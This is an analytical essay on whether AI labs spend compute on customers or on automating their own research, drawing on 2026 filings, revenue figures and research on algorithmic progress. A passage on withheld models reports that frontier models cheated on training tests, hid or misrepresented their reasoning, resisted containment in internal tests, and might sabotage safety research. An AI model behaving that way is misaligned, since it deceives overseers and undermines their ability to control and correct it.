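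Erdil and Barnett's commercial forecast has done better. They predicted that labs would earn more from models that do ordinary work than from models that help scientists with difficult reasoning. Selling AI has become a very large business, and Anthropic alone had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But Anthropic is also staking its future on automating its own research, so large sales have not led it to choose products instead. The essay contrasted office work with scientific reasoning and paid little attention to software engineering, a skill that labs can both sell and use in their own research.

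Erdil and Barnett also predicted that progress would come mainly from more computing power rather than cleverer research. The evidence is still unclear. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from threefold to tenfold, so it could be slower or faster than the growth in compute. There is also little public information about the compute used for models released since 2024. The two sources are hard to separate because labs use more compute to discover better algorithms.

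Their forecast about public opinion was partly right, but the order was different. They expected people to turn against AI after several waves of automation had cost many workers their jobs. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Most executives still saw no effect on employment at that time. Such opposition could make computing scarcer for both products and research, and a lab would then have to give up more of one to do more of the other.

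## Why a lab may automate its research without customers asking for it

A lab can justify automating a good deal of its research by comparing this year's sales with the profits on its next model. It might automate more than that comparison justifies because it fears a rival, because investors rather than customers pay for its chips, or because its founders want powerful AI whether or not it sells. A lab that decides its best model is too dangerous to sell may also see research as the next best use for it.

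### The race between labs

*Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. A race can make each lab speed up even if they would all earn more by slowing down together.

Suppose two equally good labs share a market that brings in $20 billion of profit a year. Each can spend $2 billion on automating more of its research to improve its next model faster. If only one lab does this, its model will be slightly better, and it will take 80% of the market because customers can switch easily. If both do, they stay level and split the market as before. These figures are invented. The table shows each lab's yearly profit after subtracting any spending on automation.

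| | Lab B holds steady | Lab B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds steady** | A: $10 billion, B: $10 billion | A: $4 billion, B: $14 billion |
| **Lab A speeds up** | A: $14 billion, B: $4 billion | A: $8 billion, B: $8 billion |

Lab A earns $4 billion more by speeding up, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so both speed up and each earns $8 billion, although each would have earned $10 billion if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

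The result depends on how much of the market a small lead wins. Speeding up pays when:

(leader's share − ½) × total profit > cost of speeding up

In this example, speeding up is profitable only if the leader takes more than 60% of the market. If a slightly better model won only 55%, speeding up would bring in an extra $1 billion but cost $2 billion, so both labs would keep their current pace.

Nobody knows the real share. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the quarter when, according to Mowshowitz, it struggled against OpenAI, so not all of its customers switched to the better model. But in a market growing that fast, a company can lose market share and still sell much more.

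The table also assumes that better models don't enlarge the market. If both labs sped up and total profit rose to $26 billion, each would earn $11 billion after costs and neither would regret racing. More capable models have so far brought in new buyers, so labs that cared only about profit might be happy to race.

Danger gives the two labs a better reason to want a slowdown. Suppose each lab that speeds up raises the chance of a disaster that would turn customers and governments against both, and that this added risk has an expected cost of $3 billion for each lab. Speeding up would still leave a lab $1 billion better off, because its rival bears half of the $6 billion cost. If both sped up, each would end with $2 billion. These figures leave out the harm to everyone else.

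The labs' public statements are consistent with this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. According to Fortune, Anthropic had said in June that it would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped "under the same conditions". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry in its safety policy, but says there that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits too, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

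A lab in the table would make these offers because it gains if labs slow down together and loses if it slows down alone. But a lab that doesn't want to slow down could make them too, if it expected nobody to meet its conditions.

Because labs compete year after year, each could refrain from automating more of its research as long as its rivals did too, but only if it could see what they were doing. Rivals notice a price cut at once, but a lab can hand more of its research to its own models without any outsider noticing. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Their reports could make it easier to check whether labs are keeping to a joint slowdown.

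By the same logic, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves RSI, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its share-offering filing. The filing calls for some caution, because almost every company warns investors about competitors, partly to protect itself from lawsuits. But a routine warning would not need to single out one way of doing research as essential.

Labs in this kind of rivalry are still competing for customers. A lab with no competitors would earn $20 billion whether or not it sped up, so in this example it would not spend the $2 billion. Competition makes a lab respond to future demand sooner and more strongly than it otherwise would.

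Customers matter less to a lab when the rival it fears is a foreign state. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A lab with that aim would want to stay ahead of Chinese labs even if they never competed with it for customers.

### Investors who pay for models that don't exist yet

In 2023, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost more than ten times its revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's filing. Investors had to pay the difference. A lab in this position needs to convince investors that its plans are good, and investors care mostly about models it has not built.

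Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). They closed at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Anthropic had made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, that spring. At that rate it would need about 500 years to earn $2 trillion, so investors were evidently paying for much larger profits later.

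This doesn't show that investors were paying for RSI. Sales were growing so quickly that an investor could justify a high price by expecting the growth to continue, as ordinary research produced better models for more businesses. A share price combines all of the buyers' hopes, so we can't tell from it how much each hope contributed.

Even so, automation can bring a lab money before it has produced anything, by raising investors' hopes. If signs of faster research had raised Anthropic's offer price by 1%, investors would have paid about $800 million more for the same shares. A lab that takes in $1.40 in revenue for each dollar of compute would have to use $2 billion of compute to serve customers to make that much profit.

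A lab that is raising money has a reason to talk up its automated research. *When AI builds itself* appeared in June 2026 alongside Anthropic's confidential filing to list its shares, as the marketing blog SmarterX pointed out. The company had just raised money at a valuation of about $965 billion, roughly 20 times its annualized sales.

In that essay Anthropic writes that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves", and reports faster work as the benefit. It uses "closing the loop" to describe a later stage when AI agents might build and train models themselves, but gives no date for it. The essay doesn't mention any customer who has asked for this. It says RSI could bring "enormous good" in science and healthcare, and warns that people might lose control of the systems.

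OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher by March 2028, which ABC News reported, may also be partly for investors, who want to know when to expect results. But it also gives OpenAI's staff a deadline, and missing a public deadline is embarrassing. Both companies have published warnings about recursive self-improvement (RSI) alongside their ambitions. These warnings could be sincere, though describing a technology as dangerously powerful may also impress potential investors.

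A share-offering filing should be more reliable than an essay, because American investors can sue over false statements in it. But sceptics say the filing is also promotional, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on it.

Zinner shows that Anthropic changed one passage of the filing twice in 15 days. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold requires AI to be a substantial cause of a doubling in the pace of progress.

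Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on its observations of current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so outsiders learned of the decision because the company was selling shares. He adds that outsiders can't assess it properly because Anthropic has published too little of its forecasting evidence. The forecast calls for some scepticism, since buyers of the shares would most like to hear that rapid progress is coming soon.

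Customers gain influence over a lab when their payments cover its costs. By the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure took only 48% of Anthropic's revenue. A lab that depends on revenue has to cut research if it loses customers, so its managers must be careful about taking chips away from them. Savings reduce this pressure. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz. That would pay for about eight years of compute at its early 2026 rate, but it won't last nearly that long because the company has promised to buy far more compute than it uses now. Google DeepMind also faces less pressure, because Google can support it with advertising profits.

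Going public may increase or reduce current customers' influence on a lab. Shareholders can sell after one disappointing quarter, which makes it harder for the lab to raise money or pay staff in shares. That gives managers a reason to increase sales now. But people who bought shares when the lab was worth $2 trillion need profits far larger than those of any quarter so far, and they might punish it more for falling behind on its next model than for missing a sales target.

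Investors expect customers to repay them eventually, so their money reflects demand, but only the demand they predict years ahead. Accountants can tell a lab today that they want help with tax returns, but the people who will use its models in 2030 can't tell it how much of its research to automate. If investors have guessed wrong, they won't find out from lost sales until after the money is spent.

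### Founders who want more than profit

Dario Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, writes that he moved into AI in 2014 because he had become convinced that it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. A founder with that aim might use compute for research even when serving customers would be more profitable. Suppose $1 billion of compute would earn $1.4 billion from customers and $1.2 billion from research. A founder who thought earlier cures were worth giving up $200 million would choose the research.

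Amodei's views on safety give him another reason to stay in front. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of those practices attracted them. He thinks this strategy works better for the company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". So even a founder who fears AI, and isn't only after money, can have reason to keep up with the fastest lab.

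The 2025 essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every lab serious about winning is trying to automate one job, AI research, and automates other work only to raise capital or earn money. A lab can record its own researchers at work and train models to imitate them, and faster research then helps it speed up its research further. The essay therefore predicts a year or two in which the models on sale are much worse at unrelated work than they could be, because the best staff are working on the models' research skills.

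The exception for earning money is large for a company that sells as much as Anthropic does, and it makes the essay's claim hard to test. A lab that made money to fund its research would sell much the same products as a lab that did research for profit. The two would act differently only when research no longer looked profitable enough to justify its cost.

At that point, it would matter who could stop the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. All the other shareholders voting together would still lose. The share carries no right to profits, so the founders' voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company's wealth they own.

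The founders do not have complete control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and Anthropic intends its trustees to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

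Because the founders are so well protected from shareholders, they could automate research faster or more slowly than would be most profitable. Their best-known commercial sacrifices have favored caution. Amodei says that at many points Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and the company has since delayed training its next model. IT之家 reports that in the 2 November version of its filing, Anthropic said it did not plan to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if this became possible. Anthropic was also considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control, so its plan to "close the loop" seems to stop short of full RSI, at least for now.

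A wish to cure diseases is not demand in the economist's sense, because many of the people who would benefit can't pay. Mowery and Rosenberg likewise objected to treating every human need as market demand. The wish can still overlap with demand, since patients, insurers and governments spend a great deal on treatments. A founder who wanted powerful AI for its own sake might keep building it even if no one would ever buy it, but only until the money ran out.

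### Models that a lab dares not sell

The debate over keeping the strongest models inside Anthropic and OpenAI began because staff had trouble controlling those models. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Labs train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating. Some of the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some employees think these problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

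If a lab can't sell its best model, it gives up less by using its chips for research. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a lab would earn $1.75 per dollar of compute by selling its new model but can sell only the old one, which earns $1.40. The next model will still add $20 billion a year to its profits. To pay for itself, an extra $1 billion of research compute then has to bring the next model forward by only 0.84 months, instead of 1.05. The researchers may also save more time than before, because the stronger model can help them.

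But a lab that can't sell this model may not be able to sell the next one. If it expected limits on release to halve the next model's added profit, to $10 billion a year, the research would have to save 1.68 months. A temporary limit therefore encourages research, but the commercial reason for it can disappear if the limit is permanent. Even then, the lab might make money by selling what the model produces instead of access to the model. According to Mills, some people see keeping frontier models inside the labs as a solution, with outsiders given access through products for business, science and mathematics.

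A lab that withholds a model may still respond to demand, since customers would pay for the model now and every month of delay costs sales. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which here could mean releasing the models too soon.

Whether a lab should use a model that is unsafe to sell also depends on why it is unsafe. A lab can reasonably let its own staff use the model under supervision if the danger is that customers would attack computer networks with it. But if nobody can control the model, AI research is among the worst jobs to give it. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning to investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model could undermine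 that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models.

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. While the pause lasts, these measures still favor research over sales, because researchers can use a new model after two weeks but the public can't buy it.

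The company also delayed pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He said no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

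The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The later training run can presumably use whatever the researchers discover in that time. The delay may hurt profits much more. If the next model would add $20 billion a year to a lab's profits, six weeks without it would cost about $2.3 billion. So a lab can give up substantial profits while hardly slowing the automation of its research.

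The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait for every frontier lab, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The group estimates that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

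A compulsory wait of two or three months would change a lab's choice between customers and research. During the wait, a lab could sell its new model, if it was safe enough, but could not use it to build a more capable one. Because the rule would bind every American lab, none would fall behind the others by obeying it. It would not bind Chinese labs, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

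## Whether research skill and product skill can be developed separately

AI labs have to divide their chips between customers and research, but the same AI skill can be used for both. If customers pay for the skills that AI research needs, their money also funds research automation, which leaves a lab with much less of a choice between improving its products and automating its research.

Suppose a lab could spend $500 million to train its model to manage very large programs (the figures here are invented). The skill would bring in $350 million of extra profit from customers and save the lab's own researchers $250 million. Neither benefit would justify the cost by itself, but together they come to $600 million, so the lab should go ahead. If customers and researchers needed different skills that cost $500 million each, the lab should build neither.

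### Coding as a product and a research tool

Programming comes closest to a skill that serves both research and product work. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. OpenAI released a rival, Codex, that April. Both agents plan, write, test and debug programs, and both became leading products in 2026.

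| 2026 | Claude Code's annualized revenue | Codex's weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | less than half the February figure | about 600,000 |
| Mid-February | over $2.5 billion | |
| End of April | over $10 billion | |
| June | over $14 billion | over 5 million |
| August | about $15 billion | over 20 million |

The February revenue figure comes from an Anthropic announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. The later revenue figures are outside estimates that appear in DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), which also gives OpenAI's user count for August. The June count comes from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and the January count from 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), a Chinese history of the product.

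If the outside estimates are right, Claude Code supplied nearly half of Anthropic's revenue growth between February and April. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* puts the company's total annualized revenue at $14 billion in February, and it reached $30 billion in April. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a 30 billion revenue run rate* calls the company's growth "to a remarkable degree, a single-product story", which is a little strong. Coding's full share was probably larger than Claude Code's, though, because other companies also build their own coding tools on Anthropic's models.

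Programmers were easy customers to win. DoNews points out that programmers already work at computers, with clear tasks and tests that show whether an agent has finished the job. Reed adds that they have left a huge public record of the work itself, in code, whereas for most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. The same advantages apply inside an AI lab, where much of the work is writing and running code.

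The labs became heavy users of their own agents. Anthropic says its staff at first copied short pieces of code from a chatbot, then let agents edit whole files, and now let agents run programs and hand hours of work to other agents. By June, Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company added to its working systems, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：AI 代码占比超 80%，执行力价格趋近零，人类价值转向判断力* (2026). Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there in August.

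The history of Codex suggests that customer demand can lead a lab to develop this skill. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI at first treated Codex as a research project and gave it far less money and publicity than ChatGPT. In early 2026, Codex had less than a quarter as many users as Claude Code. From February, OpenAI rapidly improved the model and the app, mainly targeting business customers. In November it was still promoting Codex to win them from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). The timing is consistent with commercial pressure, though OpenAI might have improved Codex for its own researchers anyway.

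Coding may not dominate the labs' sales for much longer. By 10 August, Claude Code's four-week growth had slowed to 5.2%, which DoNews attributes to the limited number of programmers. In June, office workers made up only about 20% of Codex's users, but their number was growing more than three times as fast. By October, Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had over 40 million weekly users, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). If new revenue comes increasingly from office work, a lab that pursues it will have to train skills besides coding.

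### Where the skills differ

Many office workers need an agent that can operate ordinary programs by reading the screen and clicking, an ability called computer use. OpenAI added it to Codex in April 2026. Anthropic built it into Claude Cowork, an office-work agent it previewed in January. An agent doing AI research mostly doesn't need computer use, because it can run experiments by typing commands.

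Skill at coding carries over even to office work. Cowork uses code to work with files and applications for people who never see that code, and office workers use Codex to prepare spreadsheets, reports and contracts. But these customers don't yet pay much. According to Rijo, business users of Claude who don't write code spend less than $75 a month each on average.

Reliability is worth more to many customers than to researchers. Models succeed only about half the time on the longest tasks that they can manage, as 虎嗅网 points out. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a piece of research code, and a test shows which ones work. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

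1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

A lab could speed up its own research with an agent that makes too many mistakes for a bank to buy it. The lab could run the agent on the same task five times and keep the best result, but a bank can't do that with a payment. 虎嗅网 reports that mistakes on complex tasks limit how much Codex sells in heavily regulated industries.

Many industries also need models to practise on tasks that have little to do with AI research. According to Reed, Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, says each one takes an engineer a week and is meant to fix a single failure in the model. At that rate, fixing a thousand failures in hospital administration would take about 20 years of engineers' time, and the model might learn nothing about training AI.

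AI research requires judgement that few customers pay for, such as knowing which experiments to run on scarce chips. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 beat people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Models also usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

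Research judgement is harder to train than coding. A test can check a program in seconds, but checking a research idea may take weeks and thousands of chips. The best practice material is probably a lab's own record of past experiments, which no customer can supply. Customers are therefore likely to pay for most of the skills of an automated research engineer, but fewer of those of an automated research director.

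### A model with narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model what could happen if research skill and product skill develop separately. They measure the efficiency of algorithms by how little compute a lab needs to train an AI system to a given level of ability. Better algorithms raise two kinds of capability. Narrow capability is skill at improving algorithms, so it speeds up further research. Broad capability is skill at the wider range of work that customers pay for, and in this model it does nothing for research. Progress in algorithms can therefore accelerate while growth in useful output does not.

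Whether customers see the acceleration depends on an extra term the paper calls a superelasticity. An elasticity measures how much broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and the superelasticity measures how that response changes as algorithms get better. If the response stays the same, product improvement speeds up whenever algorithmic progress does, but if it shrinks quickly enough, product improvement slows even while algorithmic progress accelerates.

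In an invented example, each doubling of efficiency takes a third less time than the one before but adds only half as much to the model's useful work.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time it takes | Gain in useful work | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 20% | 1.7% |
| Second | 8 months | 10% | 1.3% |
| Third | 5.3 months | 5% | 0.9% |

If every doubling had added 20%, the third doubling would have brought gains of about 3.8% a month, and customers would also have seen products improve faster.

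A shortage of data could shrink the response. More compute alone might make models better than people at optimizing algorithms, but not at practical work for which labs have little data. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization tasks. But they admit that dividing capabilities cleanly in two is a strong simplification. A model that got much better at improving algorithms would probably also get better at other work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and some customers would pay for that.

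Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, have risen fairly steadily with each multiplication of training compute, with little sign so far that the response is shrinking. The paper's best estimate of the superelasticity for overall capability is close to zero. But benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, so steady scores could hide slower progress at other work.

Narrow skill could also be too narrow for research itself. Suppose half of the compute in a training run goes into a process that AI can improve, and half into one that it can't. Even if AI improved the first process so much that it needed no compute, the lab would only double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of new models.

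### Learning from real work

Reed argues that models get good only at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the practice has to come from the real world. People have written plenty about how to negotiate or run a company, but they have hardly ever recorded each step they took while doing it. Learning from such writing is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. For example, Claude can write persuasive advice about the game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

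Simulated practice has a similar problem, because a lab has to know what success looks like before it can reward it. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. Reed predicts that an isolated model improving itself against tests would raise its scores without getting much better at the work. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In business, some of the necessary information doesn't exist until a product is on offer, because nobody knows exactly how customers will respond to it.

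If this is right, customers give labs practice as well as money. A lab that stopped selling its models to concentrate on research would lose much of that practice, and so might any lab whose customers refused to share their data. Reed suggests that labs might take over whole industries, one after another, to get this practice. He makes an exception for coding, because Anthropic is its own customer. So a lab could automate much of its research engineering without outside customers, but it would need them to make its models good at most other jobs.

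The main reply is that AI systems with better learning methods would need less practice. People often become competent at a new job within months. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow research system, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, might discover algorithms that learn from few examples and keep learning after release. Systems using those algorithms could then quickly gain skills beyond research.

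Reed answers that a model that learns quickly from examples still needs examples. This shows that models need some contact with real work, but not how much. He also doubts that a lab could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. This argument is weaker, because a lab could test a method on thousands of unfamiliar games, programs and scientific datasets.

Suppose a model must learn from 10,000 insurance claims of a certain kind before it can handle them well, and an insurer receives 100 a week. Collecting enough claims would take almost two years. With a learning method that needed only 100 claims, it would take a week. The lab would still need the insurer, but waiting for data would hardly slow the lab down.

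Past progress gives some reason to doubt that such methods will come soon. Reed cites two researchers who attribute much of the improvement in training efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms. But automated research might also improve data. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems could help design the practice tasks that engineers now build by hand.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

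A lab also needs enough compute to benefit from a better algorithm. An earlier study had estimated that new algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions were responsible.

Researchers took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design. Published estimates for other improvements brought the total to about 76 times, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency unexplained.

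Much of the missing gain appears only in larger training runs. Around 2017, researchers began to switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, which can compare many pieces at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They then extended the trend to the compute used in leading models of 2023.

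| Source of the gain | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 times |
| All three, multiplied together | about 3,360 times |

A 3,360-fold gain is nearly 12 doublings, and the first two sources account for 88% of them. Both sources help large training runs more than small ones.

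The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is stronger than the evidence for how large that advantage becomes. The biggest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than any leading model, and a small change in the trend would greatly change the figure of 352. The study also ends in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also raised the possibility that algorithms progress faster at large scale, but had too little data to test this.

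Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for automated research. Economists usually assume that a model's ability depends on the quality of its algorithms multiplied by its training compute. Suppose instead that:

ability = (algorithms or compute, whichever is smaller) × compute

A lab with algorithms at level 50 and 100 units of compute has an ability of 5,000. Raising the algorithms to level 100 doubles this to 10,000. Raising them further, to level 1,000, has no effect until the lab gets more compute. With 200 units, the lab can use algorithms up to level 200, so its ability rises to 40,000. If research works this way, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms that the lab couldn't use until customers or investors had paid for more chips.

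Cunningham and colleagues suggest that directed technical change could make rapid RSI possible without more chips. If labs found algorithms like these only because they were adding chips so quickly, an AI model improving itself on a fixed supply of compute might instead find algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs.

University researchers provide a partial test, since most have always worked with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues found small-scale gains of less than a hundredfold in 11 years, which suggests that there may not be many such algorithms to find. This is weak evidence, because universities have never put anything like a leading lab's resources into the search. A lab with fixed compute could also reject valuable methods, because some that work very well in large training runs look unimpressive in small ones, or might even make a small model worse.

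Customers' spending can therefore influence which algorithms labs look for, as well as how much research they do. As long as sales pay for more chips every year, labs will favour methods that suit very large training runs, and smaller companies can't fully exploit those methods.

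## What labs spend on automating research and what they get for it

The clearest public figures on an AI lab's spending come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its accounts to investors before listing its shares in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in revenue. In the same months of 2025, it spent $2.3 billion and took in $1.2 billion. Sacra's profile of Anthropic (2026) uses an amended version of the filing to cover the accounts through September.

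| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

The compute figures for the first two quarters follow from the half-year total and Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute for the second.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute bill rose by 78% and its revenue by only 47%. The company may have been expanding its research faster than its customer base, but higher chip prices could also explain the gap. Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute that it had bought at higher prices.

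Downing reported that less than a third of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went on serving customers. If that fraction holds for the whole $8.9 billion, Anthropic spent less than $3 billion of it on customers and more than $5.9 billion on research. Each dollar of compute used for customers then brought in at least $5.40 on average. This average should be well above the $1.40 in the earlier worked examples, which was for the last and least profitable customers a lab serves. The high average helps explain how Anthropic could put most of its compute into research and still end the half-year with an operating loss of only $693 million.

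That $6 billion covers ordinary research as well as automation. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs often use a large part of their compute for experiments. An experiment takes the same number of chips whether a person or an AI agent thought of it, so a lab could hand over most of its research to agents without changing this total much.

Anthropic's contracts commit it to far more compute. It must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, compared with about $39 billion a year at the third quarter's rate of spending. The company can decide later how much of the new capacity to give to customers.

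### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how much members of the company's research organisation use coding agents. By mid-August, the median member was using over $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay, and a member at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. Tunguz (2026), an investor, puts the median for late March at $14 a day.

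Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI doesn't pay those prices itself. But when chips are short, the price a customer would have paid is a fair measure of what the lab gives up by using them itself. At $600 a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year uses $150,000 of computing, half the $300,000 that METR treats as a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher.

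The company also reported that for every eight-hour day a person in its research organisation worked, agents ran for about 25 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour days. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. Until June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time. An agent may run all night and achieve nothing, so these hours don't measure results.

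In January, researchers mostly used agents to write code. By August they were also using them heavily for technical help and for monitoring training runs, though high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Other staff used to do some of this work. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because so few came. These changes are better evidence of useful work than running time is, because they show that the agents saved colleagues time.

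Agents still needed a lot of help. OpenAI reported that their success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the same report, the company announced its automated "research intern", based on its own measurements. Its definition requires only that the system work under human direction, so a system that needs frequent correction can still qualify.

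OpenAI has used these numbers for more than one purpose. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company released them the same weekend its chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI then repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, which argues that customers will spend more as models improve, and a lab's heavy use of its own agents also helps advertise them.

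### Why fast growth doesn't reveal the level

Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of the computing OpenAI's researchers use through coding agents has recently doubled about once a month. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in six months. Whether this growth has already changed how the company spends its research compute depends on the agents' initial share of that compute. The following table shows the effect of a hundredfold rise in that share from three invented starting points.

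| Agents' share at the start | After a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 50% |

In the first case, agents would still be a minor expense, but in the last they would use as much compute as all the lab's training and experiments together.

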